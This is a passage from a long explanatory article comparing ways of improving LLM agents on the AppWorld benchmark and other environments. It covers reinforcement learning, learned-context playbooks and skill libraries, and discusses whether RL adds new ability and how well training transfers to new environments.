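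Few companies could copy this approach, because the feedback is noisy and each update needs a very large batch. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organisations, but for now the updates go into a shared model. Sutton hopes to go much further, and in his interview with Sequoia Capital he calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills during new training, "totally curable". A small company that wants its agent to learn from this week's mistakes can more easily add tested notes to the context, and leave weight training until it has enough reliable outcomes.

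## The approaches compared on one benchmark

Most of the experiments so far used different tasks, so their results are hard to compare. AppWorld is the best benchmark for comparing the approaches, because since 2024 separate groups have used it to test frozen models, trained models, models with learned context, and combinations of these.

### How AppWorld scores an agent

AppWorld's nine apps include email, payments, shopping, music, a phone and a file system. According to the benchmark's original paper, *AppWorld*, they hold the personal data of about 100 fictitious people. It comes to as many as 30 million tokens, far more than fits in a model's context, so the agent has to write and run Python code to find what it needs.

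The benchmark has 750 tasks, made up of 250 scenarios with three similar variants each. Developers can train their agent on 90 training tasks and compare versions of it on 57 development tasks. The normal test has 168 tasks. The challenge test has 417, which need more complicated sequences of calls and involve apps that never appear in training.

Below, the task score is the ordinary success rate. The scenario score is AppWorld's stricter measure, which requires success on all three variants of a scenario. If successes were independent, a task score of 70% would give a scenario score of about 34% (0.7³). Real scenario scores are usually higher because an agent that can do one variant can often do the others.

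### LOOP: training on 72 tasks

Chen and colleagues' training method, LOOP, combines the leave-one-out advantage with PPO's limit on how far each token's probability can move. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 72 tasks from the two easier difficulty levels. The model made six rollouts per task, each with up to 40 rounds of running code and reading the result. The researchers kept the version that did best on the development tasks and ran it five times on each test.

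The trained model's nine-point lead over o1 on the normal test held on the challenge test, at 45.7% to 36.7%. Chen and colleagues also trained the same Qwen model in other ways:

| Training method | Normal task score | Challenge task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 21.0% |
| Imitating AppWorld's reference solutions | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Imitating the model's own successful rollouts | 47.9% | 26.4% |
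| The same, repeated with each improved model | 58.3% | 32.8% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse rollouts | 59.0% | 36.3% |
| GRPO | 58.0% | 39.5% |
| LOOP | 71.3% | 45.7% |

The agent's performance collapsed when it was trained to imitate the reference solutions. Their writers perhaps already knew which functions to call, so the solutions contain little of the searching and checking that an agent has to do. Imitating the model's own successes worked much better, but still left it 13 points behind LOOP. *Terrarium* (2026) offers some support from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, trained in other simulated apps. It reports that the model scored 15.8% on AppWorld's challenge tasks after imitation and 21.1% after GRPO.

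LOOP's lead over GRPO is less certain. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, started from the same Qwen model. Chen and colleagues had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues wrote a version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation and made only one update per batch of rollouts. This version scored 69.2% on the normal test, which is good independent evidence that training can add about 30 points. But the most similar method in Chen and colleagues' experiments scored only 57.2%, so set-up details may matter as much as the algorithm.

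### What the trained model did differently

Chen and colleagues compared the model's behaviour on the development tasks before and after training:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation lookups per rollout | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Code errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| "Assume" and related words per rollout | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| "Dummy" (as in a made-up password) per rollout | 0.18 | 0.029 |

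The model also became about six times less likely to submit several blocks of code at once without waiting for the result of the first.

Word counts are a crude measure, since a model can keep making assumptions without writing "assuming". In one task, though, the model's behavior did change. The user wanted to send a Venmo reminder for each payment request to a roommate that had gone unanswered for 30 days. The untrained model guessed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people. The trained model searched the phone's contacts for roommates, read the documentation for each function and sent the right reminders.

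Training on 72 tasks was surprisingly sufficient, given that a 32-billion-parameter model could easily memorise that many solutions. Chen and colleagues think varied rollouts prevented memorisation. They ran the trained model 100 times on one task, and it succeeded 98 times. Of those 98 rollouts, 94 used a unique sequence of API calls, and they followed four broad strategies. Some began with the phone's contacts, for example, and others with Venmo's social feed.

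### ACE: a playbook of small entries

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, left the weights alone and gave the model a playbook, a list of short entries that grows with experience. Each entry holds one strategy, fact or common mistake, along with an identifier and counts of how often it has helped or harmed. Their method, ACE, repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
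2. The same model, now acting as a "Reflector", reads the attempt and works out what went right or wrong. It can revise this analysis up to five times.
3. As a "Curator", the model turns the lessons into a few new entries.
4. Ordinary software adds the entries to the playbook, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates.

The last step doesn't use a language model because a model that rewrites all its notes can lose them. Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method that rewrites everything. After 60 steps on AppWorld, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

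That is a single dramatic case, but a controlled test supports the same conclusion. ACE scored 76.2% on the normal tasks with small updates and 67.3% without them.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion parameters, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. That average covers the task and scenario scores on both tests, so the comparable figure for LOOP is 49.3%, not 71.3%.

On the normal tasks alone, ACE raised DeepSeek's score from 63.7% to 76.2%, compared with 64.9% for GEPA and 64.3% for filling the context with worked examples. ACE kept most of its gain, with an average score of 57.2%, when the Reflector wasn't given the correct solutions and had to rely on signals such as whether the code ran.

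ACE can also keep learning during the test by adding entries to its playbook after each attempt. When it started with a playbook built on the training tasks, this raised its score on the challenge tasks from 57.3% to 66.0%, probably because the agent could take notes on the unfamiliar apps. On the normal test, however, it scored 69.6% with continued learning, lower than with a fixed playbook.

The gains were smaller with some other models. With a fixed playbook, GPT-5.1 rose from 61.9% to 66.7% on the normal tasks, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B from 54.8% to 61.3%.

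Building a playbook took about 2.6 hours, compared with 15 for GEPA. Using it roughly doubled the text the model read per task, from 172,000 to 366,000 tokens. The playbook is the same every time, so the provider can reuse its earlier processing, which lowers the cost. With GPT-5.1, this caching covered 92% of the input tokens and cut the input bill by 83%.

Playbooks can still become too long. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) reports that ACE's public code adds entries without effective pruning, and its own tests of ACE capped the playbook at 100 entries. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint. Its method lets an agent revise both its notes and how it takes them, and the paper reports better results than ACE in five areas, none of which is AppWorld.

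### Training a model to write its own tools

Wang and colleagues also tested combining learned context with training. Their agent writes small functions, called skills, and saves them for later tasks. For example, a function that logs in to Venmo and finds a contact could replace several steps the next time.

Without training, this lowered the Qwen model's normal task score to 30.7%, from 39.2% for the ordinary agent, and the model often used skills badly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the score to 55.2%. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on pairs of similar tasks, giving extra reward when a skill from the first task helped to solve the second. This method, SAGE, reached 72.0%.

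With its library of saved skills emptied, the finished agent's task score barely changed, at 71.4%, but its scenario score fell from 60.7% to 54.8% and its average number of steps rose from 12.1 to 16.0. Most of the improvement was therefore in the weights, while the library helped the agent finish in fewer steps and perform more consistently across variants.

The software offered the agent only skills from the same scenario, which helped it find the right ones. A real user's requests don't come with scenario labels, but matching tasks by their wording worked just as well, with scores of 72.0% and 60.1%.

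### All the scores together

Newer frozen models start much higher. *Reflective Context Learning* (Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested two small commercial models, each with a basic starting playbook. Before any learning, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 78.0% on the normal tasks and GPT-5.4 Nano scored 81.5%, both above LOOP's score.

Vassilyev and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.6 improve the playbooks, using either a simplified version of ACE or their own method, RCL. RCL compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, returns to earlier failures and keeps a record of past changes. RCL brought both models to about 89%. GEPA raised Gemini's score on the normal tasks but lowered GPT-5.4 Nano's score by five points.

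Each pair of numbers in the table is the task score followed by the scenario score. The average is of all four scores, and the year is the year of the result.

| Agent | Model size | Year | Data used to adapt it | Normal | Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, frozen | Undisclosed | 2024 | None | 48.8 / 32.1 | 30.2 / 13.0 | 31.0 |
| o1, frozen | Undisclosed | 2025 | None | 61.9 / 41.1 | 36.7 / 19.4 | 39.8 |
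| Qwen2.5, frozen | 32B | 2025 | None | 39.2 / 18.6 | 21.0 / 7.5 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5 with LOOP | 32B | 2025 | 72 training tasks | 71.3 / 53.6 | 45.7 / 26.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 with SAGE | 32B | 2025 | Training tasks and Claude's examples; skills saved during the test | 72.0 / 60.7 | 50.1 / 32.4 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, frozen | 671B | 2025 | None | 63.7 / 42.9 | 41.5 / 21.6 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 with ACE | 671B | 2025 | 90 training tasks | 76.2 / 64.3 | 57.3 / 39.6 | 59.4 |
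| DeepSeek-V3.1 with ACE, still learning | 671B | 2025 | Training tasks, then test tasks | 69.6 / 53.6 | 66.0 / 48.9 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, frozen | Undisclosed | 2026 | None | 78.0 / – | 64.3 / – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with RCL | Undisclosed | 2026 | Drawn from 90 training tasks | 89.3 / – | 71.9 / – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, frozen | Undisclosed | 2026 | None | 81.5 / – | 75.8 / – | – |
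| GPT-5.4 Nano with ACE | Undisclosed | 2026 | Drawn from 90 training tasks | 86.9 / – | 80.7 / – | – |
| GPT-5.4 Nano with RCL | Undisclosed | 2026 | Drawn from 90 training tasks | 89.1 / – | 83.7 / – | – |

These scores don't show whether learned context works better than training, because ACE and LOOP used different models. ACE finished ten points ahead of LOOP on average, but its model, DeepSeek-V3.1, has about 20 times as many parameters as LOOP's Qwen model and started 21 points ahead. LOOP gained more, 28 points against 17, but a weaker model has more room to improve.

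One partial correction is to measure how much of the gap to a perfect task score each method closed. On the normal tasks, LOOP closed 53%, ACE with DeepSeek 34%, RCL with Gemini 51%, and RCL with GPT-5.4 Nano 41%. On the challenge tasks, LOOP closed 31%, ACE with DeepSeek 27%, RCL with Gemini 21%, and RCL with GPT-5.4 Nano 33%. Neither approach clearly leads by this measure, which counts every failure equally even though the last few may be much harder to fix than the first.

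The harness probably matters too. GPT-5.1 scored 61.9% in the harness that Zhang and colleagues used, and the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano is unlikely to be 20 points better at these tasks. The starting playbook, the prompt or the reasoning settings could explain much of the gap. Nobody has published a LOOP run on one of these newer models, so we can't tell from the table whether training would still add 30 points or only five.

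The public leaderboard doesn't help much. In September 2025, when Zhang and colleagues checked it, the top entry was IBM's CUGA, a GPT-4.1 agent with an average of 60.3%. A more recent dataset, Stanford AIMS Lab's *AppWorld*, gives results for eight entries, again without the leading models of 2026:

| Model behind the entry | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55% |
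| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 47% |

The other four entries passed 27% or less. The dataset doesn't include the methods' names, but the third entry is almost certainly a trained agent. Across both tests, the untrained Qwen2.5 model would pass about 26% of tasks, and LOOP's version about 53%. The 14-billion-parameter model at the top was probably trained in AppWorld as well, since Pu and colleagues report a gain of more than 50 points there for a model of that size.

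### One model, with and without training

A better test uses the same model throughout. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, November 2026) did this with Qwen3.5-9B on 21 AppWorld tasks that mainly involve the file system, along with tasks from a code repository, a simulated laboratory and a database.

The tasks arrived one at a time, in five different orders. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only those attempts counted towards its score. It could then learn from them, and from further attempts at the same task, before moving on. Some versions of the agent updated their weights, some kept transcripts of past attempts in the context, and some did both. Unlike ACE, they did not summarise the transcripts.

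Mirtaheri and colleagues tried four rules for choosing which transcripts to keep. The table gives the range of results across those rules for AppWorld and the best result for the four-environment average.

| Weights | AppWorld, no transcripts | AppWorld, with transcripts | Four environments, no transcripts | Four environments, best with transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 57.7% | 62.6–78.2% | 28.8% | 49.4% |
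| Trained with GRPO | 61.3% | 66.1–76.4% | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| Trained by self-distillation | 44.8% | 53.7–76.8% | 27.1% | 49.0% |

On AppWorld, transcripts helped far more than training. The best rule for choosing which transcripts to keep added 20 points to the frozen model's score, while GRPO alone added fewer than four. Rules that kept only successful attempts scored about 78%, and rules that also kept failed ones scored 63% to 67%. Self-distillation, which Hübotter and colleagues used to train weights on text feedback, lowered the agent's score by 13 points.

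Combining transcripts with GRPO gave the best average across the four environments, but only by about two points. On AppWorld, the combination raised the score by seven points under one of the four rules and lowered it under the other three by amounts small enough to be due to chance.

With transcripts, the agent almost stopped looking up API documentation after the first few tasks. With GRPO alone, it looked things up about as often as before training. LOOP had increased lookups by about 60%, which makes sense for an agent that starts every task without notes on how it called the same functions earlier.

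Transcripts also made the agent careless at times. In one task, it had to read a $119 electricity bill and split it equally among the user and three roommates, requesting $29.75 from each roommate. In one attempt, the agent with transcripts requested $31.25 from each and finished without checking. It succeeded in 10 of its 16 attempts. The agent with both transcripts and GRPO more often read the requests back before finishing, and succeeded in all 16.

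This is the fairest comparison on AppWorld so far, but it favours transcripts in two ways. The 21 tasks probably include variants of the same scenario, so the transcript of an earlier success may be nearly a worked solution to a later task. The agent also had little time to train, and its score includes the early tasks, which it attempted before its weights had changed much. On the 44 database tasks, GRPO alone scored 33.1%, slightly above the 32.7% for the best use of transcripts. Training might do better than transcripts over hundreds of tasks, because the context can hold only a limited number of transcripts.

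## Does training add ability or only make success more frequent?

An agent whose success rate rises from 40% to 70% after training may have learned to do tasks it could never do before, or it may now succeed more often at tasks it used to manage on only one attempt in twenty. If attempts are independent, a frozen model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time (1 − 0.95^64). A developer with a program that recognises the successful attempt could therefore pay for more attempts instead of training, but this doesn't help with tasks the frozen model never completes.

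Extra attempts can raise scores a lot in software repair. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists DeepSWE-32B at 42.2% on SWE-Bench Verified with one attempt and 59.0% when a selection method chooses among 16. SWE-Master-32B goes from 61.4% to 70.8% with eight attempts. Both models had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so extra attempts can help even after training.

Training that only makes success more frequent can still be worth the money. A developer who relies on 64 attempts instead has to pay for them on every task, and can't use them for irreversible actions such as payments.

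### The evidence from mathematics

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They tested models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They compared pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better on single attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the untrained models caught up and usually overtook them.

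One of their experiments followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and tested it on 821 hard mathematics problems:

| Training updates | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model almost three times as likely to solve a problem on the first attempt, but it also increased the number of problems the model never solved. In the AIME 2024 math competition, an untrained model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Training tends to make a model's answers less varied, so Yue and colleagues also raised the randomness of the trained model's output to match the untrained model's, but the trained model still solved fewer problems.

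*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model. Training had corrected its answers to 29 school mathematics problems. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, so training had only made success on these problems more frequent. Longer training, however, modestly improved the model's reasoning.

### Lucky guesses and harder problems

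One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts can reach the right one through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Training made little difference on two easier problem sets and brought no improvement on a set with many physics problems.

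Lucky guesses probably explain only part of the original result. Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at the hardest AIME problems and found valid reasoning from the untrained model in five of six clear cases. They also saw the same crossover in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very hard.

A better explanation may be that the models had already seen too much mathematics. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled exactly what small models had seen by training them from scratch on arithmetic word problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the models' range, raised it by up to 42 points on longer problems. Training on much longer problems helped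 far less. If this is right, training adds ability when the tasks are slightly too hard for the model, and standard mathematics benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting the gain.

The practice tasks also have to combine skills in the way the final task does. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising separate skills wasn't enough to teach a model to combine them, whereas practising combined tasks taught both the skills and how to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that accuracy stayed near zero on most mathematics problems that needed a new kind of strategy. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reported a more hopeful result. Models trained on a number puzzle went on to solve it with longer lists of numbers and with forms of expression absent from training. These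 results suggest training an agent on whole errands rather than on searching and paying separately.

Since a model learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, it often needs outside help, such as worked solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When the team first trained the models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of their ability, and repeated the process three times, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the untrained models. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models trained only with reinforcement learning stayed below 3% on a text-manipulation puzzle. Training on worked examples brought a model to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%.

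### A test with a search tool

In all these experiments, the model writes an answer and receives a score. Yue and colleagues suggested that an agent acting over many steps might learn more, because it can encounter things in the environment that it would not have thought of.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this idea with a measure called PASS@(k,T). It is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use the environment at most T times. They ran n = 64 attempts at each question for each value of T. If c of them succeeded, the estimate is

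PASS@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked from the 64 are all failures. At k = 64, the measure just records whether any attempt succeeded, and at T = 0 it is ordinary pass@k without tools.

The second number matters because some questions seem to need several steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to search for the film, read the director's name and then search for that person. An agent limited to one search can't do this, however many times it tries.

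The test had 100 questions of each of three types. The first was mathematics without tools. The other two came from HotpotQA, where the agent could search ten paragraphs per question. One type compares two things named in the question, so the two searches are independent. In the other, like the film example, the second search depends on the first.

Zhai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same 200 HotpotQA questions, half of each type. One version imitated a written example for each question. The other used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. Imitation took about 12 minutes on one graphics chip and GRPO about 55 hours. The table gives the results with up to five searches:

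| Type of question | Attempts | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tools | 1 | 42.5% | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| Mathematics, no tools | 64 | 84% | 89% | 84% |
| Two independent searches | 1 | 18.6% | 39.8% | 27.8% |
| Two independent searches | 64 | 82% | 85% | 86% |
| Two dependent searches | 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
| Two dependent searches | 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

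The results on the dependent searches were the reverse of those in mathematics. The untrained agent did slightly better with one attempt, the two agents were about equal with four attempts, and the GRPO agent answered four more questions with 64 attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning "genuinely enlarges" what an agent can do when a task needs a chain of steps.

### How solid is the gain?

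The GRPO agent solved five dependent questions that the untrained agent never solved, and failed one that the untrained agent had solved. If training made no difference, each of these six questions would be equally likely to favour either agent, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time (exact two-sided test). The result is therefore weak evidence of new ability.

The mathematics results show how easily such splits arise. The imitation agent gained five mathematics problems and lost none, although its training contained no mathematics. Copying 200 search examples is unlikely to have taught it any mathematics.

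Zhai and colleagues report intervals above zero for the number of newly solved questions, but that number can't be negative, and two equally good agents would each solve a few questions that the other missed. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, and there was only one full run. After 850 of that run's 1,000 updates, the agent solved 78 dependent questions, one more than the untrained agent.

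Sixty-four attempts are also too few to show that the untrained agent can't solve a question. If it solves a question 1% of the time, it has about a 53% chance of failing all 64 attempts. Some of the five "new" questions could easily be ones it solves this rarely.

The results for smaller values of T raise another doubt about the paper's explanation. With only one search (T = 1), the untrained agent solved 67 of the dependent questions at least once and the GRPO agent solved 71. Most of these questions evidently don't need a second search, perhaps because the model can guess the rest. The GRPO agent also already leads by four questions here, where neither agent can chain searches. In support of its explanation, the paper reports a reading of the attempts at the five newly solved questions, which found that the untrained agent usually retrieved the right first paragraph, then wrote a bad second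 query.

Part of the gain on independent searches also depends on a harness setting, the search limit. Lowering it from five searches to two raises the untrained agent's score on single attempts from 18.6% to 31.6%, slightly above the GRPO agent's 29.9% with the same limit.

The GRPO agent solved nine dependent questions that the imitation agent didn't, and the imitation agent solved one that the GRPO agent didn't (p ≈ 0.02). The study is therefore better evidence that GRPO beats this kind of imitation than that it adds ability to the original model. Repeating the study with several training runs, more questions and a few hundred attempts at each question would be more informative than any further analysis of these results.

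### Does "reweighting" count as new ability?

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to "reweighting", in which training makes some of the model's existing strategies more likely and others less likely. In 64 attempts at a dependent question, the untrained agent used about 40 different sequences of searches on average, the GRPO agent about 45, and the imitation agent only about 15. The untrained model also assigned fairly high probability to the GRPO agent's searches.

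This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of new ability, which requires solving a problem that the untrained agent could not solve in any number of attempts. Making existing strategies more likely can't make such a problem solvable. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) cites a theorem that a model trained with this kind of reinforcement learning can produce only outputs that already had some chance of appearing before training.

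But the theorem rules out very little in practice. A language model gives almost every next token a probability above zero, so it has some chance of producing almost any text, including a correct proof or the steps of a perfectly executed task. Applied strictly, the definition would imply that training hardly ever adds ability, whatever the model could do afterwards.

Suppose a hypothetical errand requires 20 decisions, and the frozen model gets each one right half the time. It completes the errand about once in a million attempts (0.5^20). If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, it completes the errand 36% of the time. The model could already make every correct decision, but getting the same result without training would take an impractical number of attempts. On long tasks, reweighting the model's existing behavior can therefore improve results as much as adding new ability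 would. The developer still has to provide some initial successes for training to build on, through easier tasks, hints or partial rewards such as AppWorld's.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, show how much a model can gain by learning which of its existing approaches to use. They taught versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems by working forwards, by working backwards or by picking one of the two at random. Each approach suits a different type of problem. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the models that knew one approach levelled off at about 60% and 50%, while the model that knew both learned which to use and reached at least 95%. None of the models developed a new approach, so the gain depended on what the model had learned from examples before reinforcement learning.

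Training mostly seems to make agents' existing skills more dependable. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed attempts by an untrained model at long software tasks. In 59% of them, the model's code passed at least 80% of the tests for the requested change, so training often only had to help it finish the last part of the task. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) compared an agent already trained on examples with the same agent after reinforcement learning. The agent got better at choosing specialised tools, checking its own work and recovering from failed commands, although recovery remained its weakest skill.

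A developer can decide whether to train without settling what counts as new ability. They can take a sample of real tasks and run the frozen model perhaps 50 or 100 times on each task. If it solves most of them at least once, and a program can reliably pick out the successes, the developer can compare the cost of extra attempts with the cost of training. For tasks the model never solves, reinforcement learning is unlikely to help until the developer adds better tools, missing information or worked examples.

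### Imitation as a control

Reinforcement learning exposes a model to new tasks as well as to rewards, so an experiment needs a control that trains on the same tasks without the rewards. Imitation can serve as that control, but the result depends on the examples the model imitates. Zhai and colleagues built theirs from a template in which the agent searches for the exact titles of the right paragraphs, which a real agent often doesn't know. The examples also never show a failed search. AppWorld's reference solutions had similar faults, and imitating them badly hurt the performance of Chen and colleagues' agent.

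Better examples narrow the gap between imitation and reinforcement learning. *Agent-RLVR* (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model to repair software and raised its success rate from 9.4% to 22.4%. Training the model to imitate successful attempts instead raised the rate to 20.8%, nearly 90% of that gain. On AppWorld, repeatedly training the model to imitate its own successes achieved about 60% of LOOP's gain.

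The broadest comparison is by Laskar, Fu and Bhushan (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*. They trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public collections of tool calls. Imitation was best in 15 of the 18 settings where the training and test examples came from the same collection. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Collection | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO |
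|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 75.3% | 87.7% | 84.4% |
| ToolACE | 27.6% | 31.5% | 30.9% |
| Glaive | 43.9% | 47.5% | 46.4% |

Part of imitation's lead seems to come from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. When Laskar and colleagues instead updated all the weights of the 4-billion-parameter model, imitation scored below GRPO on all three collections. On xLAM, for example, imitation scored 80.4% and GRPO scored 83.3%.

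Across collections, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings and led imitation by less than one point on average. However, 18 of the 54 settings used a training mixture that included examples from the test's own collection. In the other 36, GRPO was best in 25 and led imitation by about 1.4 points on average. The gap varied widely between settings. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on Glaive scored 72.8% on xLAM with GRPO and 43.5% with imitation. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on ToolACE scored 41.4% on xLAM with GRPO and 75.5% with imitation, compared with 76.6% before training.

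The software never ran the models' tool calls. It only compared each proposed call with a reference answer, both to compute GRPO's reward and to score the final test. This favours imitation, which trains a model to reproduce such answers. It also removes most of what an agent could learn by acting, because the model never sees an error message or has to recover from its own mistake. If the reference answer for the Maui errand were an immediate payment to Alice, a model that rightly searched the messages first would get no credit for that call.

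## Does the training transfer to new environments?

An agent trained on one set of software will eventually have to use another, because a company replaces an app, updates the harness or wants help in a different department. On AppWorld, most of LOOP's gain carried over to the challenge test, which has unfamiliar apps. This first result is encouraging, but the agent operates every AppWorld app by writing Python, so a new app is only a small change.

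Suppose the agent that paid Alice through Venmo has to handle refunds at a bank. It would need different background knowledge, such as when a customer can dispute a charge. It might have to read web pages or screenshots instead of short API replies, and click instead of calling functions. The bank's software might reject a wrong action without explanation. The harness might also use different tool names or give the agent a summary instead of the full history. Any of these changes could make a trained habit useless or harmful.

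### Training in one environment at a time

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer between five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and SearchQA asks questions that the agent answers with a search engine. In TextCraft the agent crafts Minecraft items, in AlfWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid of rooms. The team used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time. They then tested each trained model in all five, with eight attempts per task. These are the scores for the 7-billion-parameter model:

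| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | AlfWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | – |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 | +6.7 |
| AlfWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 | +3.1 |
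| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 | −3.2 |

Across both models, training raised the score in the training environment by 15 to 79 points, while the average score in the other four environments changed by −3.2 to +6.7 points. The larger model gained an average of 41 points in its training environment and 3.4 in the others, about a twelfth as much. Of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 rose and 12 fell.

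The best case of transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, because good search queries are useful in both environments. Training on SearchQA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. In an example from the paper, the untrained model pasted the customer's whole request into the shop's search box and then chose an item of the wrong kind. The trained model searched for the key details and found the right item.

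Transfer to AlfWorld was much harder, and five of the eight scores there fell. AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid command, which doesn't help an agent correct its wording.

The worst case is the 7-billion-parameter model's WebShop score, which fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI lists the available actions at each step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same training raised the smaller model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4. Chance may also have contributed, since the paper doesn't report repeated training runs.

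Transfer was far stronger between easy and hard tasks in the same environment. The team sorted tasks by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Training it only on WebShop's easy tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on the hard tasks. On SearchQA, training on easy tasks raised the hard-task score from 10.4% to 21.1%, while training on hard tasks raised it to 27.0%.

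Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. This gave the best overall score in five of the ten combinations of model and environment, more often than any of the four alternatives they tried, but it isn't dependable.

### Adding more environments

A developer can also train a model in several environments, either in turn or all at once. Xi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on each of the 20 ordered pairs of their environments. Training in the second environment lowered the score in the first by only two points on average. The largest drop was nine points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA. The models also kept learning in the second environment, unlike the mathematics-trained model in the Fast-Slow Training experiments, whose score on its second task collapsed.

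The paper's summary is slightly too favourable, however, in describing scores in the second environment as matching or exceeding those from training there alone. In the final results, the scores were higher in only five of the 20 pairs and 2.3 points lower on average. That is still a small loss for a model that can work in both environments.

The more serious losses were in environments the agent had not trained in. Training in AlfWorld alone raised the BabyAI score from 67.0 to 72.9, and training in WebShop alone raised it to 79.2. Training in AlfWorld and then WebShop lowered it to 49.7, which a developer who had tested each stage separately would not have expected.

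In a few longer experiments, the team trained the model in all five environments in turn. The results were about as good as those from training on a random mixture of all five, although the model forgot more of AlfWorld and SearchQA. One model can therefore learn all five environments, but these experiments don't show whether training on a broad mixture helps with a new one, because none of the five was held out for testing.

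### Which environments transfer best?

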